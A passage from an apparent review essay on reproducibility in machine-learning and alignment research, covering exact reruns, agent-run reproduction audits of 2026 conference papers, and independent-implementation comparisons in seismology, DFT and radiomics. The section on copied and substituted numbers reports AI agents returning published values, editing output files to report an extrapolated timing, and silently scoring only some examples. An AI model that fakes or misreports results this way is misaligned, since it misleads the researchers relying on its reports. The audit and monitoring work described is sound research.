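Joshi and colleagues also gathered data that could show how often interpretability findings replicate. They searched citations, GitHub issues, Alignment Forum posts and authors' retrospectives, and coded each finding as replicated, partly replicated, failed or without evidence. They published no totals, and the part of their analysis script that would tabulate the results is disabled. They used five papers to calibrate the coding, and describe one of these, on the algorithm a network had learned, as independently replicated by several groups.

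Even with totals, such a count would be hard to interpret because the coding scale doesn't separate reruns from reimplementations, and a search of public sources misses failed attempts that nobody wrote up. Gundersen and colleagues also warn that results from language models with secret code and training data could be almost impossible to reproduce independently.

### Whether exact repetition is worth doing

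Chris Drummond argued in 2009 that repeating an experiment exactly teaches researchers little. According to Raff in The Gradient, Drummond thought rerunning an author's code was desirable but not enough for good science. A paper should contain what the authors learned, and if nobody can get the result without their code, the paper may have missed something important. *On the State and Importance of Reproducible Experimental Research in Parallel Computing* (2013) reviews the case for reproducible research and calls Drummond's a "well-argued, dissenting opinion".

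A calculation shows why researchers might learn so little from an exact repeat. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a finding is real and a 50% chance that it comes from a quirk in the code. These percentages and the others in this table are invented.

| | Exact rerun | Reimplementation |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a match if the finding is real | 99% | 70% |
| Chance of a match if it comes from a quirk | 99% | 20% |
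| Chance that it is real, after a match | 50% | 78% |
| Chance that it is real, after a mismatch | 50% | 27% |

Reimplementing a method can show whether a result depends on a quirk in the original code, because a new program probably won't have the same quirk. An exact rerun can't show this because it repeats the quirk.

However, the 99% is optimistic. Gundersen and colleagues cite three surveys in which researchers ran released experiments and could repeat only 25%, 26% and 32% of the studies. A rerun can therefore reveal that the materials are incomplete or don't produce the published number. It also gives researchers a starting point, because someone who can't get the original result with the original code is unlikely to find out why a new program gives a different one.

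In *Unreproducible Research is Reproducible* (2019), Bouthillier, Laurent and Vincent make the related argument that a rerun with a fixed seed can succeed even though the conclusion is wrong. Suppose methods A and B both have an average accuracy of 80% across seeds, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. A researcher runs each method once, gets 81.0% for A and 79.6% for B, and concludes that A is better. Anyone who repeats this with the same seeds on the same system will get the same two numbers, but with new seeds B will score higher about half the time.

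*Reproducibility in Evolutionary Computation* describes the seed as a random factor, meaning that an experiment tries only a sample of the possible seeds but its conclusion is supposed to hold for all of them. Repeating the same seed adds nothing to the sample. With 20 seeds per method, the standard error of the difference in the example would be about 0.3 points, so an apparent advantage of 1.4 points would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

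Exact repeats can agree with each other and still be wrong. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) tested this by restarting AI agent runs from saved states. Five restarted copies agreed with one another in all 24 states tested, but they differed from the original run in at least nine. The copies all began at the same point in the sequence of random numbers, but the original run had reached a different point. Comparing the copies with the original run, or with one rebuilt from the start, revealed the problem, which comparing them only with each other would have missed.

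These are good reasons to vary an experiment, but a variation is informative only if researchers record what they changed. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models with reinforcement learning, describes a number that "wouldn't reproduce". The cause was a change in a software dependency, though it looked like ordinary variation between seeds. The guide recommends recording the model version, the software versions and a hash of the evaluation script so that researchers can trace such a change.

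Suppose a second team changes five settings and the finding disappears. If only one change is responsible and the team has a list of all five, it can find the cause in at most three more runs by restoring about half of the remaining possible settings each time. Without a list, the team doesn't know what to restore, and even a successful reproduction could simply mean that both teams used the same defaults.

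## Reproduction audits run by AI agents

Gundersen and colleagues spent up to 40 hours on each paper, and at that rate a team can check only a few dozen. In 2026, several groups gave this work to coding agents, which can edit files and run programs. This allowed much larger reproduction audits, which are planned checks of many papers with stated rules for success. Most of these audits are reruns. They also create a new problem, because someone has to check what the agent did.

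### Thirty-six papers with human reference runs

The ReproBridge experiment by Wang and colleagues is the most carefully controlled of these audits. The team started with 742 Spotlight papers from ICML 2026, a major machine-learning conference. Of these, 241 had code and were not purely theoretical, and the team drew 50 of them at random. They excluded six with missing code or other materials, four that needed too much computing power and four that relied on closed models, leaving 36.

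The main tables of these papers supplied 1,463 tasks, each a single number. The team left out the numbers for baselines, so the experiment doesn't show whether the papers' comparisons with older methods hold up.

Five people, working on separate servers, reran each task from the same commit. They could use coding agents but had to inspect the scripts and settings themselves. If the paper didn't specify the seeds or the number of repetitions, they had to choose them before seeing any scores. They couldn't repeat a valid run just because its result was far from the published one. A published number counted as reproduced if it fell inside the prediction interval around the five results.

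| Outcome of the human runs | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Published number matched, and the five results were close together | 701 | 47.9% |
| Published number matched, but the five results varied more | 328 | 22.4% |
| The experiment ran, but the number didn't match | 183 | 12.5% |
| Missing files, broken dependencies or faulty code prevented a run | 186 | 12.7% |
| The task needed too much computing power or restricted access | 65 | 4.4% |

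The first two rows total 1,029 tasks, or 70.3%. Papers without usable code had already dropped out, so this is not a reproduction rate for ICML. Before combining the five results, the team checked all five setups against the paper and a common definition of the task. The variation among the results therefore shows how much an agreed experiment varies from run to run, not how differently five people would have interpreted the same paper.

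The agents attempted only the 1,029 tasks that people had matched. Each agent received the paper and either the released code or what Wang and colleagues call a refined artifact. Anthropic's Opus 5 had built these artifacts beforehand while working through the papers. Each contains repaired code, an installation procedure, scripts that launch the experiments, and a guide to the settings and repairs. An attempt succeeded if a new run gave a number inside the interval and a separate auditing agent, OpenAI's Codex, confirmed no violation, such as a copied value.

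| Model | Success with released code | Success with refined artifact |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 72.3% | 91.6% |
| Sonnet 5 | 76.5% | 93.3% |
| Opus 5 | 89.2% | 94.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.6% | 90.8% |
| Average | 76.4% | 92.6% |
| Gap between best and worst | 21.6 points | 3.9 points |

The agents had the released code but still failed on nearly a quarter of the tasks that people had already shown to be reproducible, so an agent's failure to reproduce a paper is weak evidence against it.

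Some of the improvement came from fixing bugs. In one paper's code, the test-image loader gave all 10,000 images the same label. Gemini's runs produced a loss of 8.898 with that code and 2.288 with the refined artifact, compared with 2.303 in the paper.

Passing on only the files from an earlier attempt helped less than passing on the full refined artifact. In a smaller test with Sonnet 5 on 287 tasks, success was 73.9% with the released code, 81.2% with the code, scripts and logs from an earlier run, and 93.0% with the full artifact. Removing any one of the artifact's four parts lowered success by 3.1 to 5.2 percentage points. That is a difference of 9 to 15 tasks in a single evaluation, which is too few to tell which part matters most.

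### Whether the gap between models measures missing information

If a paper's materials specified everything, a weaker model could follow them about as well as a stronger one. The gap narrowed from 21.6 to 3.9 points, which suggests that much of a strong model's advantage lies in working out what the materials leave open. The gap reflects several factors, so it does not measure undisclosed choices alone.

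The refined artifacts also included fixes for bugs and installation problems, which are obstacles rather than undisclosed choices. Wang and colleagues attribute only about 35% of the recoveries they reviewed to clearer specifications of what to measure and how the program's output corresponds to the paper's tables.

Some of the gap also comes from agents that got the right number in the wrong way. In the first of three evaluations, Gemini matched 869 published numbers using the released code, but the auditor rejected 173 of those matches. Counting every match as a success would reduce the gap in that evaluation from 21.6 to 15.2 points. The rejections may themselves partly reflect incomplete materials, because with the refined artifacts the auditor rejected only 6 of Gemini's 938 matches.

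The gap also depends on the tolerance. With the narrower 80% interval, it was 34.3 points with the released code and 5.5 points with the refined artifacts. It depends on which tasks the team kept, too. The agents never attempted the tasks that people couldn't reproduce, and some of those may be the ones whose materials leave the most details unspecified.

The four models may have agreed because they all followed Opus 5's choices. That would be real implementation-level agreement, but of the kind a shared library produces, and a wrong choice would spread in the same way. Across the four models, the refined artifacts turned 813 failures into successes and 136 successes into failures, 64 of them from two papers. Listing the choices each model made from the same code and comparing them field by field would measure more directly what the released materials leave open.

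### A conference audit with an author checklist

At STAI-X 2026, Dong and colleagues asked authors to fill the gaps themselves instead of leaving them to an agent. Authors had to resolve any problems before their accepted papers were published. They completed a checklist with one row for each figure or table of results in the main text. Each row gives the script and command to run, the expected output and running time, how closely the numbers should agree, and whether the data are available. Authors also state whether their code reproduces all, part or none of the result, and explain why if it doesn't reproduce all of it. The completed checklist is much closer to a configuration record than the "yes" and "no" answers on most conference checklists.

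The audit covered 133 results in 36 papers. One agent spent up to 30 minutes checking each result. A second agent reviewed the evidence and decided whether the authors needed to explain or repair anything. Human reviewers had to approve each request before the authors received it, and decided when to close it.

| | Authors needed to act | No action needed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The check produced new output | 3 | 45 | 48 |
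| The check did not | 17 | 68 | 85 |

The share of checks that produced output, 36%, would be a poor measure of the papers' quality. Most failures needed no action, often because a full run would have exceeded the time or computing limit, or because the authors had said in advance that their code covered only part of the experiment. In three cases, the code ran without an error but didn't pass because the output was incomplete or didn't match the paper.

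The 20 requests went to the teams behind ten papers. Fourteen concerned missing code, nine of them in a single paper. All ten teams updated their code, and the reviewers eventually closed all 20 requests. In six cases, however, the agent recommended closure after confirming that the missing code was there, without a full run to reproduce the result.

Human reviewers corrected some of the agent's mistakes. For one paper, the agent reported missing code because it had looked for a calculation only in the script the authors named, and a reviewer found the calculation elsewhere in the repository. People made all the final decisions, so the success of the process is not evidence that the agents could run it alone.

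To test the checklist's contribution, Dong and colleagues audited the ten papers again, three times with completed checklists and three times with blank ones. The agent marked author action as needed in 58.1% of its assessments with a completed checklist and 71.8% with a blank one. The team takes the lower rate as a sign that the authors' information helped the agent. That seems likely in many cases, but the comparison doesn't show which requests for action were justified, so fewer requests were not necessarily better.

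In at least one case, the completed checklist led agents to miss a real problem. The authors had specified that a table should come from saved results, and all three agents with the completed checklist followed this instruction. An agent with a blank checklist traced the numbers further back and found that the code that generated the data used a different threshold from the paper's. The agent's judgements also varied between identical runs. Given the same completed checklists three times, it judged that 22, 25 and 21 of the 39 results needed action.

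An audit at MLSys 2026, a machine-learning systems conference, used a similar exchange between agent and authors. According to Dong and colleagues, authors fixed or explained the problems that the agent found, and the agent checked their replies. For some papers, the agent read the authors' training logs instead of repeating the training. Dong and colleagues do not report how many papers were audited or how many errors were confirmed.

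### Thousands of attempts at ICML papers

The ICML 2026 Open Reproductions initiative was far larger and much less controlled. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, organised it with the research site AlphaXiv. Anyone could enter, and several people could attempt the same paper. In *Reproducing ICML 2026*, a guide written for the agents, Hugging Face asks them to test a paper's major claims one at a time and record the work in a public logbook.

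Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers in 19 days. An automated judge then assessed the evidence for each claim. It found that 51% of the papers had at least one verified claim and that 266 papers (12%) were fully reproduced. In 23% of the papers, it found at least one claim that an attempt had falsified or contested.

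The 23% is not an error rate. Dong and colleagues report that authors confirmed some of the problems and corrected their papers, but don't say how many. They also report that the organisers had to withdraw a claim that a paper's result was wrong, because the reproduction compared running times expressed in different units. For example, 2 seconds and 2,000 milliseconds are equal, but look a thousand times apart if the units are ignored. A check that the program ran would not catch this mistake, because it can happen without the code failing.

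Hugging Face says its team read the prizewinners' logbooks before confirming the winners, which leaves nearly everything else to the automated judge.

For 242 papers, independent reproduction attempts gave conflicting results. These conflicts could be very useful for studying whether people implement the same method, because different people worked from the same paper and their logbooks record what they did. Somebody would still have to compare the logbooks to tell whether a conflict came from ambiguity in the paper, a small-scale test or an agent's mistake.

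A smaller audit of the same conference had worse results. 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology press, describes the audit by SAI, an organisation co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago. SAI reviewed all 168 papers that ICML had selected for talks and completed 105 reproductions. It reproduced more than 80% of the claims in only eight papers and more than 40% in 34. The article also gives the number of papers with public code as 104, so either SAI completed one reproduction without public code or one of the counts is slightly wrong.

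This does not necessarily contradict the 70.3% in ReproBridge, because the two audits counted different things. Wang and colleagues removed papers with unusable materials and then counted individual numbers, whereas SAI scored each paper on all the claims it could test. The SAI figures also combine problems in the papers with failures by the person or agent running the code, and ReproBridge shows that these failures can be common.

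### Agents that check interpretability research

*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) reports the audit closest to alignment research. The auditing agent, MechEvalAgent, examined 30 pieces of work in mechanistic interpretability. Ten were repositories by human researchers. In another ten, an AI agent had tried to replicate a published finding, and in the last ten, an agent had investigated an open question, such as which circuit handles sarcasm.

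MechEvalAgent answered pass-or-fail questions about three things. For coherence, it checked whether the code and results supported the stated conclusions. For reproducibility, it ran the code and tried to repeat the experiment. For generalizability, it tested whether the finding also held for a new model or new inputs, which a rerun cannot show.

More than 90% of the projects failed at least one question on reproducibility, and 80% failed at least one on coherence. Many of the failures had mundane causes, such as missing packages or arrays of the wrong shape. AI agents produced two-thirds of the work, so these figures don't describe published interpretability papers.

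Another failure involved a circuit for predicting acronyms. The original research agent had reported a score of 0.66 for the correlation between the circuit's logits and the expected ones. The replications found an overlapping circuit but scored it at 0.72 in all three runs. Bai and colleagues traced the difference to the original agent, which had calculated its score on only some of the examples. The agent hadn't disclosed this choice, and an auditor who looked only for results that got worse would have missed it.

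Three human experts evaluated the projects using the same questions. They found 87 failures, of which MechEvalAgent caught 67 (77%). It also reported 51 that the experts had not reported. The experts rated the agent's assessments above 4.7 out of 5 on average, so they evidently accepted many of the extra findings, but all three were members of the research team. The comparison also favours the agent, because it ran three times and a failure in any run counted, while each project had only one human evaluator.

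Agreement with the experts fell from over 80% when the agent could run the code to about 45% when it had only the written report or could read the code but not run it. The restricted versions also marked too many projects as failing. At least on these questions, an agent that only reads a paper is a poor substitute for one that repeats the experiment.

### Copied and substituted numbers

An agent with access to the paper can copy the number it is supposed to reproduce, or one from a results file in the repository, without measuring anything. Dong and colleagues cite a benchmark of social-science papers in which agents sometimes returned the published numbers when missing materials made a reproduction impossible. Giving the agents the paper slightly improved their accuracy overall, so withholding it to prevent copying would have made them slightly less accurate.

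Other agents measure something different from what the paper measured. In one ReproBridge attempt, an agent had to time a training run. It measured 32.5 seconds, extrapolated to the full dataset, and edited the files after the program had finished to report 206 seconds. Both times fell inside the interval, so a reader could not have detected the substitution from the numbers alone.

Some of the ICML logbooks contain a more open version of this. JIghomena, in *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, tested a small language model on ten maths problems as a stand-in for a paper about dividing a model's work between a cloud server and a local device, and used the same kind of test for a paper about handling long texts. The model scored 70% in one logbook and 30% in the other, but neither score is evidence about either paper's method. Both logbooks describe the tests as "toy-scale" and claim no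 verified results, but someone who only counted logbooks would record two reproductions.

The audits used different safeguards against this:

- Baek and Pradel (2026), in *Artisan*, require the agent to write a script that produces the result when someone runs it, and check that the script calculates the values instead of copying stored ones.
- Bai and colleagues hid the original report from the agent that repeated the experiment. A separate agent then compared the results. They also blocked changes to the source files, after noticing in early versions that the agent might edit them.
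- At STAI-X, the agent worked on a copy of the code, and the system saved the command and raw output of every attempt for authors and reviewers to inspect.
- Wang and colleagues left the published numbers visible but had an auditing agent trace each reported number back through the output files and logs to the script. A second agent tried to refute each accusation before it counted.

Wang and colleagues also tested their safeguard. Two people examined 818 results from eight papers, including those that no agent had flagged, and found that 39 were invalid. Codex had caught 31 of them (79.5%) and wrongly rejected 4 valid results. An auditor based on Claude had caught 24 (61.5%) and also wrongly rejected 4. An audit could therefore miss some copied numbers, though false accusations seem rare.

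### Gaps that an agent fills without saying so

When a paper doesn't specify something, an agent usually picks a value itself. In one ReproBridge paper, neither the text nor the code explained how to combine four distances into the single number in the table. Sonnet 5 added them up and reported 60, but the published figure, 15, was their average. The mismatch revealed the guess, but if Sonnet 5 had guessed correctly, the result would have counted as a success and the missing detail would have appeared only in the agent's working notes.

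A more capable agent can fill more gaps in the documentation on its own, so its success is weaker evidence that the documentation is complete. Wang and colleagues therefore have the agent that builds the refined artifact record each gap, where it occurs, how and why the agent resolved it, and which results it affects. Readers can then disagree with the agent's choices, but the record does not prevent wrong choices, and later agents may adopt them without question. When paper and code conflict, the agent is told to follow the paper and flag the conflict, so it may reproduce a typo in the paper.

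The STAI-X checklist deals with the same problem earlier by asking the authors, who know the answer. It settled some questions quickly, but as the threshold example shows, it can also lead the agent to miss a gap that the authors hadn't noticed.

### What auditing agents miss

An auditing agent may overlook a mistake because it would have made the same one. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Zhaohe Dong (2026), who was not part of the STAI-X team, tested a system meant to avoid this by using models from different companies to write and audit the work. The system also runs deterministic checks, which are programs that test fixed rules and always give the same answer for the same input.

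In the first experiment, a small Claude model wrote short Python functions. The auditors then read 150 correct functions and 110 faulty functions that had passed the visible tests but failed hidden tests. A second experiment used code for steps in scientific problems. The table shows how often the code was flagged in at least one of eight readings.

| Code and auditor | Faulty code flagged | Correct code flagged |
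|---|---|---|
| General code, auditor from another company | 30.0% | 16.0% |
| General code, stronger model from the same company | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| Scientific code, auditor from another company | 87.7% | 68.7% |
| Same scientific code, with the task description focused on the step | 72.8% | 36.0% |

A detection rate is hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate. Suppose that 10 out of 100 scientific programs are faulty and the auditor performs as in the last row. It would flag about 7 of the faulty programs and 32 of the 90 correct ones, so fewer than one flag in five would be correct. The auditor's actual performance may be somewhat better, because some of the supposedly correct code did depart from its description and some of the benchmark's tests were unreliable.

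The experiment in the second row doesn't isolate the effect of using different companies, because the two auditors also differed in how they sampled their answers, and the same-company model was much less willing to call a fault serious enough to block the code. When Zhaohe Dong counted every finding, however minor, the same-company model flagged 59.1% of the faulty functions and the other auditor flagged 34.5%. The same-company model also flagged more of the correct code, 34.0% against 19.3%.

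ReproBridge offers another test, since both of its auditors inspected the same matching results. These figures are for attempts with the released code.

| Model that ran the experiments | Matching results | Rejected by Codex | Rejected by Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 805 | 63 | 41 |
| Sonnet 5 | 838 | 51 | 4 |
| Opus 5 | 961 | 43 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 869 | 173 | 119 |

Sonnet and Opus are Claude models, and the Claude auditor rejected almost no results from the two newer ones, as one would expect if an auditor shares the habits of the model it checks. But for Sonnet 4.6 it rejected about two-thirds as many results as the Codex auditor did, nearly the same proportion as for Gemini, so a shared developer can't fully explain the difference between the auditors. The refined artifacts improved every model's success rate under both auditors, so the finding that they help is more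 reliable than any individual rate.

Gaps in the specification also limit what auditors can detect. Every reading by the first three groups of auditors missed the same 57 of the 110 faulty functions. Two models later judged that, for 44 of these, the written specification had never determined the behaviour that the hidden tests required. This figure is tentative because one of the models was the agent that had run the research, and the functions were classified after the results were known. The explanation still makes sense, since an auditor can't recognise a departure from an undisclosed choice.

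Deterministic checks and model auditors tend to miss different things. Zhaohe Dong created research reports with false numbers. A check that each number matched its source caught all 49 reports that disagreed with their own results file or log, but none of the 25 in which the same false number appeared everywhere. The model auditor flagged 23 of those 25 and identified the actual fault in 21. Of 140 faulty datasets, a deterministic check caught 92, the model caught 65, and the two together caught 112.

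Checking every finding a second time can reduce false alarms. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues had one agent compare 87 papers with their released code and a second agent try to refute what the first found. The system reported 609 discrepancies. Eleven researchers evaluated 120 of them and judged 1.7% to be incorrect, and 10% to be either incorrect or trivial. This error rate is much lower than the false alarms on scientific code would suggest, but it covers only the findings that survived the second check, not the discrepancies that the system missed.

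## Comparisons of independent implementations in other sciences

The audits described so far check one paper at a time against its own code or results. In several other fields, researchers have compared many independently written programs for the same method by running them all on the same input and measuring how much the outputs differed. These studies show how much disagreement to expect and what a similar comparison in alignment research would need.

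### Nine packages for seismic data

Oil and gas exploration companies record sound echoes from underground and process them in about 30 mathematical steps. Hatton and Roberts (1994), in *How Accurate Is Scientific Software?*, compared commercial packages that do this. Hatton (1997), in *The T-Experiments*, explains that the industry suited such a test because it had independent programs for the same published algorithms. Scientists tend to swap code, but these companies were rivals and had developed their software in secret.

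Hatton and Roberts compared nine packages, all written in the same programming language, that processed the same recording. A 46-page document fixed the order of the steps and the value of every setting that a user could change. The comparison covered the outputs after each of the 14 steps that used published algorithms.

| Point in the processing | Approximate disagreement |
|---|---|
| After reading the data | 0.001% |
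| Step 4 | 8% |
| Steps 6 to 10 | 30% to 100% |
| After a data compression step | 20% |
| Step 14, where geologists interpret the result | 100% |

The percentages are a normalized average of how far each package was from the mean of all packages. People could see the differences in the processed images once they reached about 5%. The table leaves out the shifts of one or two time steps that some packages had introduced into the data, because Hatton and Roberts corrected these first.

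Hardware explains little of the disagreement. When one package ran on different machines, the results agreed to four significant figures, whereas the nine packages agreed to only one. Hatton blames faults in the software. In several cases the team reported a discrepancy to the developers, who found a fault and removed the discrepancy by fixing it. This is good evidence that faults caused those discrepancies, but the team did not trace all of the disagreement this way. *Defects, Scientific Computation and the Scientific Method* notes that each fix brought the packages closer together, but that nobody could check the answer they were converging on because the rock was inaccessible.

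The experiment also included 20 steps with proprietary algorithms. Geologists used the same name for each step in every package, but the details varied between companies. Disagreement between packages was two to seven times worse than for the published algorithms. Most alignment methods are more like the proprietary steps, since their names leave many details open.

Raff and Farris (2022), in *A Siren Song of Open Source Reproducibility*, argue that machine learning is repeating this history. They cite work in which results from the same models agreed to only about one significant figure across software packages or hardware. They also suggest that released code can delay the discovery of errors, because nobody has to write a second version. Their example is word2vec, a widely used method for turning words into vectors, where six years passed before anyone publicly documented that the code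 performs different steps from those in the paper.

### The delta gauge

Physicists have had more success with density functional theory (DFT), a way of calculating the properties of materials from quantum mechanics. *Reproducibility in density functional theory calculations of solids* (Lejaeghere, Bihlmayer and colleagues, 2016) compared 40 versions of the method, run in 15 programs. The team of 69 developers and expert users made 18,602 calculations on crystals of 71 elements.

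They compared equations of state, which give a crystal's energy at each volume. The delta gauge reduces the difference between two such curves to one number:

1. Calculate the energy at several volumes with each method and fit a smooth curve.
2. Shift the curves so that both have a minimum energy of zero.
3. Take the difference between them at every volume within 6% of the equilibrium volume V₀.
4. Square the differences, average them and take the square root.

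In symbols, for methods a and b,

Δ = √( ∫ [E_b(V) − E_a(V)]² dV / 0.12V₀ )

where the integral runs from 0.94V₀ to 1.06V₀. The overall figure is the average over all 71 crystals.

An invented example with five volumes shows the arithmetic. Energies are in thousandths of an electronvolt (meV) per atom.

| Volume relative to equilibrium | −6% | −3% | 0% | +3% | +6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 18 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 18 |
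| Method B | 20 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 16 |
| Squared difference | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

The mean of the squared differences is 2, so Δ is about 1.4 meV per atom.

To judge whether the differences between programs were small, Lejaeghere and colleagues converted differences between high-precision laboratory measurements into the same unit. For copper, silver and gold, two sets of measurements differed by 1.0 meV per atom, while the most exact programs differed by 0.8 meV per atom on average. They therefore treat methods within 1 or even 2 meV per atom of each other as equivalent for practical purposes.

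The most exact programs, called all-electron codes, model every electron in the crystal. Faster programs replace the inner electrons with an approximation read from a file of "potentials". The table gives the average Δ between these faster methods and the all-electron codes.

| Program | Older potentials | Newer potentials |
|---|---|---|
| CASTEP | 6.5 (1998) | 0.7 (2015) |
| GPAW | 3.6 (2010) | 1.6 (2012) |
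| VASP | 2.0 (2007) | 0.6 (2015) |

A paper that names the program but not the potentials could therefore leave out the choice that matters most.

Experts chose suitable settings for each of the 40 methods separately instead of using a shared configuration, and most of the recent methods still gave nearly the same curves. This is implementation-level agreement, but only when experts choose the settings carefully, because the team found that a program's default settings could shift a curve by a few meV per atom.

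In a separate test on osmium, the team matched the settings of four all-electron codes as closely as it could. Three then agreed to within 0.04 meV per atom. The fourth differed from them by about 0.2 meV per atom, partly because it used a different formula for the effect of relativity on the electrons. Matching the settings had removed enough other variation to make this small difference visible.

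### A larger set of crystals

*How to verify the precision of density-functional-theory implementations* (Bosoni, Beal and colleagues, 2023) extended the comparison to 960 crystals, ten structures for each of 96 elements. Most of these crystals are not stable in nature, but two programs that solve the same equations should still give matching results for them.

Bosoni and colleagues also corrected a weakness in the delta gauge. If the crystal in the example were twice as stiff, all the energies would double and so would Δ, even though the volumes from the two methods would differ by no more than before. Their new measure, ε, divides the difference between the curves by how much the curves vary. In the example, ε is 0.19 at either stiffness. They call values up to about 0.06 excellent and up to about 0.2 good.

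Two all-electron codes agreed excellently on 883 of the 960 crystals, by both ε and a second new measure. Only four crystals fell outside the good range. The average of the two codes then served as a reference for nine faster approaches, which varied considerably more. Developers used the reference to find and improve weak potentials.

The agreement depends on fixing certain settings. One setting, smearing, controls how sharply the program separates filled electron states from empty ones. For one structure of erbium, the energy curve can have two minima at very different volumes, and the smearing determines which is lower. Bosoni and colleagues therefore list the settings that anyone using the reference must copy. They also warn against using the reference for other purposes. For example, using it to compare the energies of different oxides can give errors of 1 eV per atom, a thousand times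 the difference that Lejaeghere and colleagues considered negligible.

### Consensus on medical image features

Radiomics researchers calculate numerical features from medical scans, such as the texture of a tumour, to try to predict how a disease will develop. Different programs often gave different values for the same feature of the same image. In *The Image Biomarker Standardization Initiative*, Zwanenburg, Vallières and colleagues (2020) asked 25 teams to calculate a common set of 174 features, each team using its own software. Many features have extra settings, which brought the number of values to 487.

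The first test image was an artificial one called a digital phantom. *Benchmarking features from different radiomics toolkits / toolboxes* (2020) describes it as a block of 5 × 4 × 4 cells, each holding a whole number from 1 to 9. Such a simple image needs no processing, so any disagreement must come from the feature calculation. The same paper notes that some programs calculate kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails of a distribution are, while others subtract 3 from it under the same name, so users have to correct the value before comparing it with the standard.

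For each feature, the organisers rounded the submitted values to three significant digits and took the most common one as a tentative reference. They then counted the teams whose values matched it within a tolerance.

| Matching teams | Consensus |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 3 | weak |
| 3 to 5 | moderate |
| 6 to 9 | strong |
| 10 or more | very strong |

A reference value counted as valid only if it had at least moderate consensus and more than half of the teams that submitted a value had matched it. For example, if ten teams submitted values and four matched the reference, the consensus would be moderate, but the reference would not be valid because the other six teams disagreed with it.

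The teams received the results about every four weeks and corrected their software or asked for clearer definitions. Between September 2016 and March 2019, the share of features with weak consensus on the phantom fell from 76.8% to 0.4%. The first figure probably exaggerates the original disagreement, because a feature that only two teams had submitted would count as weak even if they agreed. The last figure shows that the teams could settle nearly all of their differences after seeing each other's results, but it does not measure independent agreement.

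A second phase used a real lung scan with five fixed configurations for processing the image. Starting this phase later let the organisers distinguish errors in processing from errors in calculation. By the end, 169 of the 174 features had valid references. In a final test on scans of 51 patients, nine teams reproduced most of these features very closely (166 of them on CT scans). However, the organisers had first removed any feature for which a team's software did not match the references, so the test provides little evidence about uncalibrated software.

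The references are still in use. *QICOM* (2026) tested a program for evaluating medical images against the phantom's values and tolerances. *Radiomics and the Image Biomarker Standardisation Initiative (IBSI)*, a later review, says that even when programs agree, the features' values can still change with the scanner settings and with where someone draws the outline of the tumour.

### Programs that fail together

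Independently written programs can agree and still be wrong. In N-version programming, engineers have several teams write a program from one specification, and the system accepts the majority's answer. This approach assumes that separately written programs fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption.

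Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions of one program. According to Ganssle, editor of *The Embedded Muse*, each version went through one million automated tests. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports that the versions were extremely reliable individually, but that several failed on the same input substantially more often than expected. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the versions failed independently at the 99% confidence level, though only for the problem in their experiment.

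Programs can fail on the same inputs even if their programmers never communicate, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that 2,000 inputs out of a million are hard, and that each program fails only on a random half of these. Each program then fails on 1,000 inputs, or 0.1%. Two programs would both fail on about 500 inputs, compared with about one if their failures were independent. A majority vote among three programs would be wrong on about 1,000 inputs, no better than a single program, compared with about three if failures were independent.

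When two programs both give a wrong answer, comparing them reveals the problem only if their answers differ. Their answers cannot differ if the question is yes-or-no, such as whether a text is deceptive.

Agreement between implementations does not rule out a shared error. The two codes used for Bosoni and colleagues' reference solve the equations with the same general technique, so they could share an error. Lejaeghere and colleagues' comparison gives some protection against this because it included all-electron codes that use other techniques. In radiomics, the most common value could have resulted from a shared mistake. For the phantom, the organisers guarded against this by calculating exact values by hand for all features except those describing shape. They had no such check for the lung scan.

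Independent versions of a program used to be expensive, but The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun using language models to produce many versions. If one model writes all of them, they may well contain the same misinterpretations of the specification.

### What alignment research already has

All four comparisons needed a shared test input and several independently written programs, and the three scientific ones also needed a way to decide how much numerical difference was acceptable. Alignment research has parts of each of these requirements in place.

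| Requirement | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Shared test object | Small open models, public prompts, synthetic features with known values | Agreed reference outputs for common probes, steering vectors and circuits |
| Numerical tolerance | Prediction intervals for reruns; limits on output errors in TransformerLens | A tolerance based on how large a difference would change a conclusion |
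| Independent programs | Several interpretability libraries, which Neuronpedia has compared on more than 50 models | Many teams that write their own code for one method and submit results |

The first two gaps look fairly easy to fill for a simple method. A phantom for the difference-of-means probe could be a file with four activation vectors: (4, 1) and (2, 3) for deceptive texts, and (1, 1) and (1, 3) for honest ones. The averages are (3, 2) and (1, 2), so the probe is (2, 0). A program that returns (1, 0) has probably rescaled the probe to length 1, and one that returns (−2, 0) has subtracted the groups in the wrong order.

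A second phase could give every team the same texts, model and written configuration, and have them collect the activations themselves. This would separate differences in tokenization, layer numbering and pooling from differences in the formula. Finding enough independent teams would be harder, because so many researchers build on the same few libraries.

### Where the comparison fails

Physicists distinguish precision, how closely programs agree on the solution to given equations, from accuracy, how well that solution matches nature. Both DFT studies measured only precision. They could do so because every program used the same approximation for the part of the theory that nobody knows exactly. With that approximation fixed, a crystal's equation of state is a well-defined mathematical quantity, and programs should approach the same curve as their numerical settings improve.

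"Deception" and "evaluation awareness" have no such equations. If a model plays a liar because the user asked it to, researchers can reasonably disagree about whether its false statements are deceptive. They would then choose different texts for the probe, and greater numerical precision would not make their results converge. Noël's 36 prompt pairs gave opposite trends with model size even when the scoring code was the same. Ten perfect implementations would reproduce all 36 trends without showing which one to believe.

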